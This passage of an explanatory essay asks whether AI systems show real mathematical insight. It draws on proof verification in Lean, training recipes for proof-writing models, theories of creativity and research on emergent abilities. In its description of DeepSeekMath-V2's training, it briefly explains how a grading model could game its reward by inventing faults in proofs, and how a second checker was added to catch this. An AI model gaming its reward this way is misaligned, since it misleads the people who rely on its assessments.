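# Creative mathematical insight in AI: whether it would be a break in kind, and how to recognise it

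## What is in dispute when an AI is said to have had a mathematical insight?

A mathematical insight is an idea that makes a problem tractable and that would not come from routine use of the standard methods for that problem. Mathematicians have always credited one another with insights, but the argument over whether to credit AI systems too is newer. It recurs each time a system solves a hard problem in a way that specialists did not foresee. Some observers think the system had a new idea, while others think it applied known methods faster and more persistently than any person could.

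As of December 2026, AI systems have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change to about mid-May. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in August a quarter of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before formal review) acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. AI systems can therefore do research mathematics, but it is much less clear what kind of ability they have.

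### Conjectures, proofs and open problems

A proof derives a statement, step by step, from statements that mathematicians already accept, and ultimately from axioms, the basic assumptions they adopt without proof. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* gives the simple example that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Trying a few pairs illustrates the pattern, but the proof covers every pair. Any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even.

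Examples alone can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but nobody has proved. An open problem is a question nobody has answered. Often the task is to prove a conjecture or find a counterexample, a single case that shows the conjecture is false. Competition problems may be extremely hard, but somebody already knows the answer. The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school students, give graders a guide that lists every solution the organisers know of.

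The same theorem can have different kinds of proof. One proof may use long case analysis or calculation with no organising idea, while another may depend on one observation that makes the rest easy. Both establish the theorem equally well, but people are inclined to see insight only in the second kind.

### How a language model comes to write a proof

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next; software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. An LLM produces a proof in the same way as a letter, though usually after a long stretch of working-out. The first stage of training uses an enormous quantity of existing text, including mathematics. This makes insight hard to identify, because a step that looks inspired may come from an article in the training data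 that none of the human experts had read.

Developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many problems and the training makes its successful attempts more likely. The simplest version rewards a correct final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain that this falls short for proofs because a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and many theorems have no number to check. They trained a second model, a verifier, to read a proof, list its faults and score it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). It first learned from scores given by human experts. The verifier could still get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults, so a further model checked whether the faults existed. They then used the verifier to train the proof-writing model.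 About three quarters of that model's reward depended on the proof, and the rest on how accurately it assessed its own work.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *QED-Nano* that the leading companies keep most of their training methods private. Qu and colleagues published the full recipe for their own, much smaller model. It first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. Then, during reinforcement learning, it made 16 attempts at each problem, and a grading model marked each attempt from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme. The team left out problems that the starting model already solved at least 70% of the time and those on which none of its attempts succeeded.

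That second omission was for efficiency, but it shows how RL works. If every attempt fails, there is little to reward, so the method mostly strengthens what the model can already do once in a while. Much of the disagreement is about whether many rounds of this can produce an ability the model lacked at the outset. Neither team's reward includes a bonus for originality. Shao and colleagues' scoring gives a tedious case analysis the same score as an elegant argument if both are sound.

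For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues had the trained model write 64 candidate proofs, ran 64 checks on each, revised the best ones and repeated this for up to 16 rounds. A proof that reads like a flash of inspiration may therefore have been selected from hundreds of drafts. Human mathematicians also discard many attempts before reaching an insight, so search on this scale does not rule out insight, but it does make the finished proof a poor record of how the system found it.

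### What Lean checks

Someone then has to check that the proof is right. For AI-written proofs, this increasingly means using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. By the early 1900s, mathematicians had settled on axioms and logical systems meant to guarantee that a proof's conclusion was true if every deduction was explicit, however long the proof (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Lean puts this into practice. Its library, Mathlib, has over two million lines of definitions and proofs and covers most of an undergraduate degree, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). A small core program called the kernel checks proofs without any of an LLM's statistical guesswork, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

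Lean's kernel is software and has had bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. De Moura, who created Lean, has responded by shipping four additional kernels, one of which comes with a proof of its own consistency. Users can now check the same proof with several independent programs, and a false theorem would have to pass all of them.

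The weaker point is the statement that Lean checks. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a short piece of Lean code that seems to state this. The code's statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though no proof of it would pass. A competent reader would spot the error in seconds, but a current attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Of the roughly 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

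Even when the statement is right, the proof that Lean has checked may not be the one that people read. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean code for one of OpenAI's best-known results did not match, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The written proof and the checked proof may therefore rest on different ideas, which is a problem for anyone looking for the idea behind a result.

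If all of that is in order, a Lean certificate establishes that the theorem is true, but not whether it is new or important. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Lean also accepts a laborious proof as readily as an ingenious one.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go much further, arguing that being formalisable in this way is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do its job in mathematics. They say that some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable and that a machine that merely produces correct ones has not yet contributed anything. It is hard to accept that formalisability is unnecessary for a theorem on which others must build. But their claim that it is insufficient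 does not depend on this, and it is the claim relevant to insight, because correctness alone does not show that a proof contains an idea worth having.

### Why creativity would be the informative result

In July 2025, shortly before that year's IMO, Greg Burnham wrote an essay about what the contest could reveal for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI. He thought that the gold medal everyone was watching for might mean very little. The score needed for gold depends on how the human contestants do, and people and machines find problems hard for different reasons. If the problems happened to suit brute-force methods, a system could win gold without showing any ability it had not shown the year before.

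Burnham called one possible outcome, evidence of creative problem-solving, "the big one." No score would show it, so someone would have to read the solutions and judge how the systems had found them.

Burnham's account of what makes a problem hard is useful well beyond school contests. All IMO problems require rigour and a competent grasp of the advanced school syllabus, and the easier ones require little else. The harder ones also require one or more of abstraction, creativity and depth. *Abstraction* means deriving general truths about the subject of the problem when working through formulas is not enough. *Creativity* means coming up with something new, beyond straightforward use of background knowledge. *Depth* is the number of steps in a solution. (When mathematicians call a theorem deep, they usually mean instead that it reaches far beyond its own subject.) The very hardest problems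 combine all three, with many steps that each involve a novel abstraction.

Depth is the easiest of these demands for a machine that can work quickly for a long time. A proof can run to thousands of routine steps without involving any abstraction or creativity. Burnham suspected that most mathematicians would regard such reasoning as a dead end for interesting problems.

Burnham thinks it matters whether a correct solution is also creative because of what this suggests about generalisation, meaning how well a system copes with tasks unlike those it trained on. A system that succeeds only close to its training data can be very useful, but people must first supply the methods or the practice problems. If AI can go well beyond that data, breakthroughs become more likely in many fields, including ones where nobody knows how to write the practice problems. In 2025 Burnham saw little evidence that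 AI could do this. Some of the few examples came from game-playing systems trained with a great deal of RL, which AI companies were by then applying to language models on a growing scale.

Thirteen months later the matter was still open. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) includes among its questions how far RL generalises and whether AI can come up with "new ideas". It also reports an impression, gathered from mathematicians, that AI's insights so far were of a kind humans regularly have. This was in August, before the largest results of the year.

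### Three questions that people run together

Burnham defines creativity as coming up with "something new", which could refer to the theorem, the route to it, or a machine's ability to find that route. Whether the *result* is new depends on the mathematical record. Whether the *process* was creative depends on how the system reached the result and what it had to work from. Whether the *ability* is new for AI depends on what earlier systems could do. The strongest claim about ability is that there has been a qualitative break, an advance that gives a system an ability it lacked rather than more speed, reliability or range in one it had.

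An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A builder wants to cover an oddly shaped floor of 40 squares with 20 planks, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. A simple program tries every arrangement and reports that none works. The result is new, though minor, because nobody has asked about this particular floor before. But the program found it by exhaustive search, which computers have been able to do for decades.

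A language model asked whether 20 planks can cover the same floor might colour the squares alternately dark and light, like a chessboard. Every plank must cover one dark square and one light one. The floor has 21 dark squares and 19 light ones, so 20 planks cannot cover it. This proof has an organising idea and fits in three sentences. But colouring arguments are standard in olympiad training, and a model whose training data included olympiad handbooks would be applying a standard method to a standard kind of problem.

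Suppose, finally, that the developers had removed all colouring arguments from the training data and the model still produced the same proof. The result would be no newer, because any olympiad coach would recognise the trick. But the process would be creative by any ordinary standard, and the ability would be new for AI if no earlier system had done anything like it.

The two colouring proofs are identical, so Lean would accept both. The difference lies in the training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect. Burnham raised a version of this issue in 2025, noting that a contest problem might be solved with a trick from a niche journal that no contestant could be expected to know, whereas LLMs have read nearly everything. Using the trick would not be cheating, but it would be weaker evidence of the system's mathematical skill if it removed the need for a creative step.

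Mathematicians who work with these systems have the same difficulty describing what happened. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Ernest Ryu, who had used ChatGPT to settle a decades-old question, said that the work was not "the most creative thing", though not easy either. Nicolás Libedinsky, who had looked at another system's intermediate reasoning, said that a human who produced it would count as extremely creative. Ravi Vakil, who had gone back and forth with a model until a new proof emerged, was unsure whether the idea belonged to the people or to the model. These remarks are compatible because they concern different systems and different pieces of work, and Vakil's doubt is about how to divide the credit for shared work.

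Burnham's reason for caring about mathematical insight in AI has to do with the process and the ability, and hardly at all with the result. Settling a famous conjecture by a method already in the system's training data would be valuable for mathematics but would show little about how far AI can generalise. Rediscovering a known theorem could show much more, provided the system could not have learned the idea from someone else.

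## What is mathematical creativity, and is it more than recombining known ideas?

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book *The Creative Mind*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two kinds of creativity. An idea is *P-creative* (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and *H-creative* (historically creative) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is therefore also P-creative. A child who works out one of Euclid's theorems without having read it has had a P-creative idea, which is impressive even though it adds nothing to mathematics. Historians are concerned with H-creativity, but Boden thinks that anyone trying to understand how people come up with ideas should study P-creativity.

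Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone mending a torn sleeve. The girl deserves full credit unless an adult had steered the conversation that way and already supplied some of the key ideas. We can usually find out whether a child had this kind of help, but we seldom can for a language model.

Boden thinks a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. She also thinks we should ask how creative an idea is and in what way, and that it is a mistake to ask simply whether it is creative.

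### Combining, exploring and transforming

*Combinational creativity* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The result is surprising because the combination was possible but unlikely.

*Exploratory creativity* takes place inside a conceptual space, Boden's term for a structured style of thinking that a community shares, such as a school of painting or a branch of chemistry. The new idea is surprising because people hadn't realised that the style allowed it. Conceptual spaces vary greatly in size. People have already made every possible move in noughts and crosses, whereas chess remains practically inexhaustible.

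*Transformational creativity* changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Under the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé proposed that it was one, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

Boden finds transformation the most exciting kind of creativity, but she thinks the vast majority of historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory. In 2009 she thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds for a computer, because a program could pair concepts endlessly but lacked the knowledge of the world needed to tell which pairs were interesting. Language models have removed a good part of that obstacle, so an apt combination from a machine is much less astonishing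 now than it would have been then. But a system that knows a great deal may still be poor at choosing what to discard.

### A chessboard with two corners missing

If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cannot cover the 62 squares that remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

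John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, conjectured in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964) that this puzzle would be very difficult for theorem-proving programs. He pointed out that the puzzle is easy to state in formal logic, but the usual proof does not translate readily. In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), he used the puzzle to illustrate his definition of a creative solution as one that uses concepts absent from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it. The colours qualify because they have no bearing on whether a domino fits, and most people start by ignoring them.

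Shmuel Winograd of IBM answered the puzzle with a proof he called non-creative because it didn't use colours. The top row has seven squares. Dominoes lying within the row cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares to cover there, so an odd number stick down again, and so on across all seven boundaries between rows. The sum of seven odd numbers is odd, so the number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same argument for columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

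Others then competed to find the least creative proof. Marvin Minsky of MIT started from the two-square diagonal next to a missing corner. Both squares need dominoes that reach into the next diagonal, which has three squares. One square there is still bare, so its domino must reach into the four-square diagonal, and so on. In the end, three dominoes reach the long diagonal from each side. They cover six of its eight squares, and no domino can cover the other two.

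McCarthy eventually decided that these proofs were creative too. He thought the only non-creative ones came from programs that turned the puzzle into a logical formula and mechanically showed that no set of values satisfied it. The formula had 256 yes-or-no variables, one for each square and each direction in which a domino could project from it.

The difficulty with his definition is that "general knowledge" varies. For somebody who has trained for olympiads, it includes colouring, so the same proof no longer counts as creative. McCarthy made a similar point when he noted that how much of an idea one has to spell out depends on the person or program that must complete the solution.

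A more recent proof makes his distinction between people and programs less clear. In a 2018 competition for solvers of such yes-or-no problems, no entrant could settle the 20 × 20 version of the puzzle within 5,000 seconds. Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019), in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, used a stronger proof system and found a short argument that does not use colour. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. So if any covering exists, one exists without the stacked horizontal pair, and a solver can ignore every arrangement that contains it. Ruling out this pattern and one like it shrank the search so much that they could produce a proof for a 50 × 50 board in about a second.

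Heule and colleagues found the argument while studying proofs that one of their programs had generated. A few statements stood out because they were so short. The program had found them by mechanical search, and people then saw how they could be used, so it is hard to say who had the idea.

### What "transforming a space" means

The colouring proof fits all three of Boden's categories. It combines colours with counting. It also belongs to a familiar style, because mathematicians often look for a quantity that stays the same in every arrangement. And someone who thinks only about placing dominoes would have to change how they think to find it.

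This happens because Boden does not say exactly what the rules of a space are. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to repair the account by making it formal. He begins with a universe U of all possible concepts and adds three sets of rules:

- R defines the space, by determining which members of U count as the right kind of thing (a sonnet, say, or a proof).
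- T describes how a particular creator moves about in search of new concepts.
- E determines how valuable a concept is.

The conceptual space is then C = {c ∈ U : c satisfies R}. A creator using T may reach only part of C, and may sometimes reach points outside it.

Wiggins argues that Boden did not distinguish R, the agreed rules, from T, a creator's technique. Separating them gives "transformation" two meanings. Kekulé changed R, in his case the rules for what a molecule could be. A change in T gives one creator a new way to reach concepts that the rules already allowed. For example, an expert organist and a first-year student may both know the rules of Bach's harmony, but only the organist can harmonise a tune at sight.

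Many solvers rely on resolution, a simple rule for deriving new statements from old ones. The shortest resolution proofs of the chessboard puzzle grow exponentially with the size of the board. If only short proofs count as valuable under E, such a solver's space contains nothing of value on a large board. Wiggins calls this *conceptual uninspiration*, and a better search cannot fix it. In his terms, Heule and colleagues changed R by allowing a new kind of step. The colouring proof was always legitimate for a mathematician, so it was already in her space. If her technique does not lead to it, she has *generative uninspiration* and needs a new T.

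So the same proof may require one solver to transform the space and another only to improve their technique. If R allows anything that follows from the accepted axioms, nearly every new proof was already in the space, however brilliant it is, and only something like a new axiom would change R. Wiggins considers a change in T smaller than a change in R because it affects one individual and not the rules that everyone shares. That seems right for the organist but wrong for mathematics, where people publish their techniques and others soon adopt the good ones.

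Changing the rules of a conceptual space does not guarantee an important result. Wiggins points out that a change might admit only one dull new concept, while ordinary exploration might find something valuable that everyone else had missed. He also describes transformation as exploration one level up, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden replied that the two still differ, because only transformation alters any of the space's initial rules. But she conceded that the boundary is not clear-cut. Even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

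Wiggins also requires that a creator who transforms a space be aware, in some sense, of the rules. Otherwise the result is a happy accident. Such awareness would be difficult to establish in an AI system, and it is not much easier to establish in people.

### Poincaré, Hadamard and the unconscious filter

The best-known first-hand account of mathematical creativity comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. In a 1908 lecture, he recalled how he had discovered a family of functions, which he named Fuchsian, more than 25 years earlier. For two weeks he tried to prove that no such functions could exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that a class of these functions did exist. Some time later, he went on a geological excursion. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus,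 he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He said that nothing in his thoughts just before had prepared him for this idea. He verified it when he got home.

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, following Graham Wallas, described four stages of invention in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). In *preparation*, the mathematician works hard and consciously on a problem, often without success. During *incubation*, she leaves it alone. In *illumination*, the idea suddenly comes to her, and in *verification*, she checks it and works out the details.

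Both men believed that the mind goes on combining ideas unconsciously during incubation. They also believed that producing combinations is easy and that invention consists of choosing among them, since almost all are worthless. The worthless ones seldom reach awareness. Poincaré thought that a sense of beauty guides the choice, because harmonious combinations catch the attention and also tend to be the useful ones.

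Poincaré's theory is one of recombination, and he applied it to his own best work without feeling that it diminished him. In his theory, the talent lies in choosing which combinations to keep. AI systems also make such choices. The proof-writing system that Shao and colleagues built drafts many candidates and keeps the best, although it scores them for correctness and not for beauty.

These stories are weak evidence about how minds work. Poincaré was describing events from decades before, and people don't usually report the omnibus rides on which they had no insight. A rest may also help because it lets people abandon a bad approach. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, cites a classic psychological finding that people confidently misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. That should make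 us cautious about Poincaré's unconscious filter, and equally about any rule that credits people with insight because they can describe having had one.

### Four sources of new concepts

Poincaré took the ideas being combined for granted. Gangloff asks where new mathematical concepts come from, and thinks there are at least four answers.

Some new mathematical ideas come from mathematicians reflecting on their own practice. In 1936 Alan Turing modelled a human clerk calculating from a rulebook as a mathematical object, the Turing machine. George Boole had done something similar with reasoning when he reduced "and", "or" and "not" to algebra.

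Others come from the sciences. In the 1950s mathematicians usually had no way to tell whether two Bernoulli shifts, which are abstract models of repeated random trials, were equivalent. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai redefined the physicists' notion of entropy so that it applied to these systems. Two shifts with different entropies are not equivalent. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved the converse, that two shifts with equal entropy are equivalent.

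Solving a hard problem can also require a new concept. By 1824, Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves all fifth-degree equations. Some of these equations can be solved that way, but nobody knew how to tell which. Évariste Galois associated each equation with a group of permutations of its solutions, and showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved with arithmetic and roots. Gangloff contrasts this with problems that require only an example or a counterexample, which people and machines can often find without any new concept.

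The last source is connecting distant fields. Sometimes the connection can be found by computing the right quantities on both sides. In 2021 mathematicians used a machine-learning model to find a correlation between certain algebraic and geometric measurements of knots, and then found the theorem that explained it. Gangloff thinks connecting fields is much harder when no such correspondence is available.

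He adds a distinction that applies to all four. People sometimes conjecture something because they have noticed a pattern, and sometimes because it would lead to another result they want. Gerhard Frey's conjecture was of the second kind. He built a curve from a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and proposed that the curve would break a rule that mathematicians expected all such curves to obey. This gave others a reason to prove the rule for enough curves to exclude the counterexample.

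Gangloff believes that skill in one of these modes probably does not carry over to the others, and he draws a conclusion from this about what more computing power can achieve. The historical cases do not establish that much, and he admits that several of the harder modes might be a single constructive ability set off by different situations. The taxonomy is more persuasive as a warning that a hundred ingenious counterexamples from a system would be very little evidence about whether it could do what Turing did.

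### The idea and the way of reaching it

McCarthy deliberately defined creativity as a property of solutions and left out the solver. Duede (2025), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, distinguishes creative *products* from creative *approaches*. He says philosophers disagree about what makes an approach creative but broadly agree that an approach isn't creative if it relies on guessing, luck, a random process, or checking every possibility by brute force.

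Duede illustrates this with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Carl Friedrich Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, or 5,050 in all. Someone else might arrange dots in a triangle with 100 rows, place a second copy upside down against it, and count half the dots in the resulting 100 × 101 rectangle. A computer can add the numbers one at a time. All three methods give the right answer, but the computer's doesn't use any structure in the problem.

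A proof that relies on heavy machine calculation can still contain an idea. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Nobody can check every map, because there are infinitely many. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that every map must contain at least one configuration from a finite list, and that none of these can occur in a smallest counterexample. Asvin G. (2026) reports in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* that the checking covered 1,482 configurations and took over a thousand hours of computer time. Duede still regards the proof as potentially creative, because the machine was carrying out a plan that two mathematicians had devised. The creativity in a long proof may therefore lie in how its author reduced the problem to cases.

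A creative product does not always come from a creative approach. For example, a pupil who has memorised Gauss's trick can write it out without being creative.

### If every new idea is a recombination

The deflationary view is that mathematical creativity is only rearranging what people already know. Taken literally, this is probably true. McCarthy's formal version of the colouring proof defines the colour of a square as the remainder when the sum of its two coordinates is divided by 2. The concept missing from the puzzle is therefore built from addition and remainders, which children learn in primary school. Even Gangloff, who is not a deflationist, accepts that every new definition is at some level built from existing pieces.

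If all mathematical creativity recombines known ideas, then Galois was recombining them too when he founded group theory, using permutations that earlier mathematicians had already studied. An AI system therefore can't be criticised just for recombining known ideas. A critic has to say what distinguishes a great recombination from a routine one.

One candidate is the distance between the ideas being combined. Poincaré thought that the most fertile combinations often join elements from widely separated fields, though he added that most such combinations are sterile. As Gangloff observes, mastering one field takes up most of a career, so few people are able to connect two. A model trained on the literature of both fields does not face that limit, so a connection between them may be strong evidence of creativity in a person but only modest evidence in a model.

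Compression looks more promising. Asvin G. notes that a ten-step proof with a hundred choices at each step has 100¹⁰ possible paths, far too many to search. A good concept shortens the search. A failed attempt to place the dominoes reveals almost nothing about whether another would work, but counting the colours once answers the question. He proposes judging a concept by how much more information it yields for the same amount of searching. But he does not think brevity is enough. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard mathematical measure of compression, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. It does not reflect how anyone would find that program, or what new questions a concept opens up.

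Asvin G. also distinguishes concepts that help a solver choose among existing moves, such as a chess player's sense of danger, from concepts that create a new move. Leonhard Euler created a new move when he considered whether anyone could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once. He counted the bridges at each piece of land instead of trying routes. A walker who enters a place must also leave it, except at the start and finish, so only those two places can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four places did, so the walk was impossible. Asvin G. holds that language models cannot create such concepts, because their concepts stay fixed while they work on a problem. That conclusion seems hasty, because a model can write a new definition into its working and then reason with it, much as a person does on paper, even though its internal settings stay fixed.

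On reuse, Asvin G. suggests that a concept which helps with only one problem is closer to a trick. Colouring does well by this standard. Minsky's calculation, as he gave it, is specific to the 8 × 8 board, while the colouring argument works whenever the two missing squares have the same colour. If their colours differ, a covering always exists, so colour decides every case with two squares missing. When more squares are missing, some boards have equal numbers of each colour and still cannot be covered. Colouring also proves that a knight cannot start in one corner, visit every square once and finish in the opposite corner. Euler's idea found much wider use. His points and connections became graph theory, and his formula relating the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid later helped to found the study of surfaces.

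Gangloff similarly predicts that if an AI system ever discovers a genuinely new concept, it will be short and other results will come to depend on it, whereas a counterexample is typically long and specific to its problem. Reuse is probably the best of these signs, but it is slow to appear and depends on other people taking an interest. Galois's main paper on equations, for example, did not appear in print until 1846, 14 years after his death.

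## When would an advance be a difference in kind and not of degree?

Other mathematicians may take decades to reuse a new concept, but people want to know what an AI system can do in the week it appears. They need quicker signs of a qualitative break, and there are four candidates:

- Performance jumps well above the trend of earlier systems.
- The new system solves problems that the older one could not have solved at any feasible budget.
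- The new system produces a kind of work that no earlier system produced, above all new theory.
- The ability carries over to fields unrelated to the one in which the system acquired it.

The jump gets the most attention, and it is probably the weakest of the four.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a proof has 50 steps, all of which must be right, and errors in different steps are independent. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the proof in about 0.5% of its attempts. At 99% accuracy per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. The system makes the same kinds of slip as before, only less often, but someone who sees only the finished proofs will think it has gained the ability to do this kind of mathematics.

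The longer the proof, the more a gain in accuracy per step can look like a new ability. In a five-step proof, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 59% to 95%, which is too small a change to look like one.

A pass mark can also make steady progress look like a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score z = a log s + b, which rises steadily with model size s. If a benchmark reports only whether z is above some threshold, the reported ability goes from 0 to 1 at a single point. The cutoff for a gold medal at the IMO is one such threshold.

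In real proof-writing, unlike in the 50-step example, a system can go back and repair a mistake. If a system with 90% accuracy per step could spot every bad step immediately and try again, it would need only about 56 attempts on average to complete all 50 steps. Adding a good checker to an existing model can therefore sharply increase the number of proofs it finishes without making it any better at thinking of the next step.

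### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

AI researchers had a long argument about jumps of this kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of such abilities. They also warned that a test which gives no credit for partly correct answers could make gradual gains look like emergence, though they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation.

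Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring explained nearly all the apparent jumps in ability. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with a probability of roughly p^L, as in the 50-step proof. When they scored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong digits, the scores improved steadily instead of jumping. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from which many of the claimed examples came, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

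*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On two sets of multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve only once a model's prediction error fell below a certain level. This held even under continuous measures, such as the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

Luck also affects whether progress looks smooth or sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment on many copies of the same models, which differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. The researchers tested how well the copies could extend what they had learned about addition to longer sums. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. A researcher who trained only one copy of each size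 could therefore see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on which copies they got.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for real jumps. The researchers followed ten copies of a small language model at each of five sizes through training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. All ten copies at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller copies never did. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on. When the researchers transplanted the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most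 of the ability.

This is hard to dismiss as an effect of scoring, because a known change inside the model produces it. But the tasks are simple and the models small, and the larger models learned the tasks earlier and more reliably on average. An individual model can therefore change abruptly while models in general improve gradually.

Even a real jump would not establish a break in kind, because a faster computer or a better checker might cause it. A new ability can also arrive gradually, as when a child takes a year to learn to read. Wei and colleagues adopted a definition of emergence that goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, in which "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." If that is right, enough differences of degree can add up to a difference in kind, and we cannot tell from the shape of the curve when they have.

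### What the older system could have done with more attempts

A more informative test is whether the older system could have solved the problem with more compute. AI researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The system with 90% accuracy per step has a 0.5% chance of completing the 50-step proof in one attempt. Given 1,000 attempts and a reliable checker such as Lean, its chance is 99.4%. By this criterion, the rise from 0.5% to 95% was not a break, because the older system could already produce the proof. Researchers have used the same comparison to study what RL adds to a model.

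The criterion has to specify a *feasible* budget, because with an unlimited one no advance would count as a break. A program that wrote out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and had Lean check each one would eventually find every proof Lean can check, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach anything interesting.

But smooth progress can make an infeasible problem feasible. At 50% accuracy per step, a system would complete the 50-step proof about once in a quadrillion attempts, which nobody could pay for. At 90%, a modest budget would be enough, though the system would differ only in being more reliable.

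The result means more if the difficulty is concentrated in one step. Suppose the older system gets each of 49 routine steps right 99% of the time, but the remaining step needs an idea that it proposes once in a million attempts. It will complete the proof about once in 1.6 million attempts. A new system that proposes the idea one time in ten, but is no better at anything else, will succeed about 6% of the time. An advance in insight, as opposed to general reliability, ought to look something like this.

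People have often been too quick to rule out what larger versions of existing systems could do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and about three times as many parameters, later passed the test.

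### Gowers's measure of difficulty

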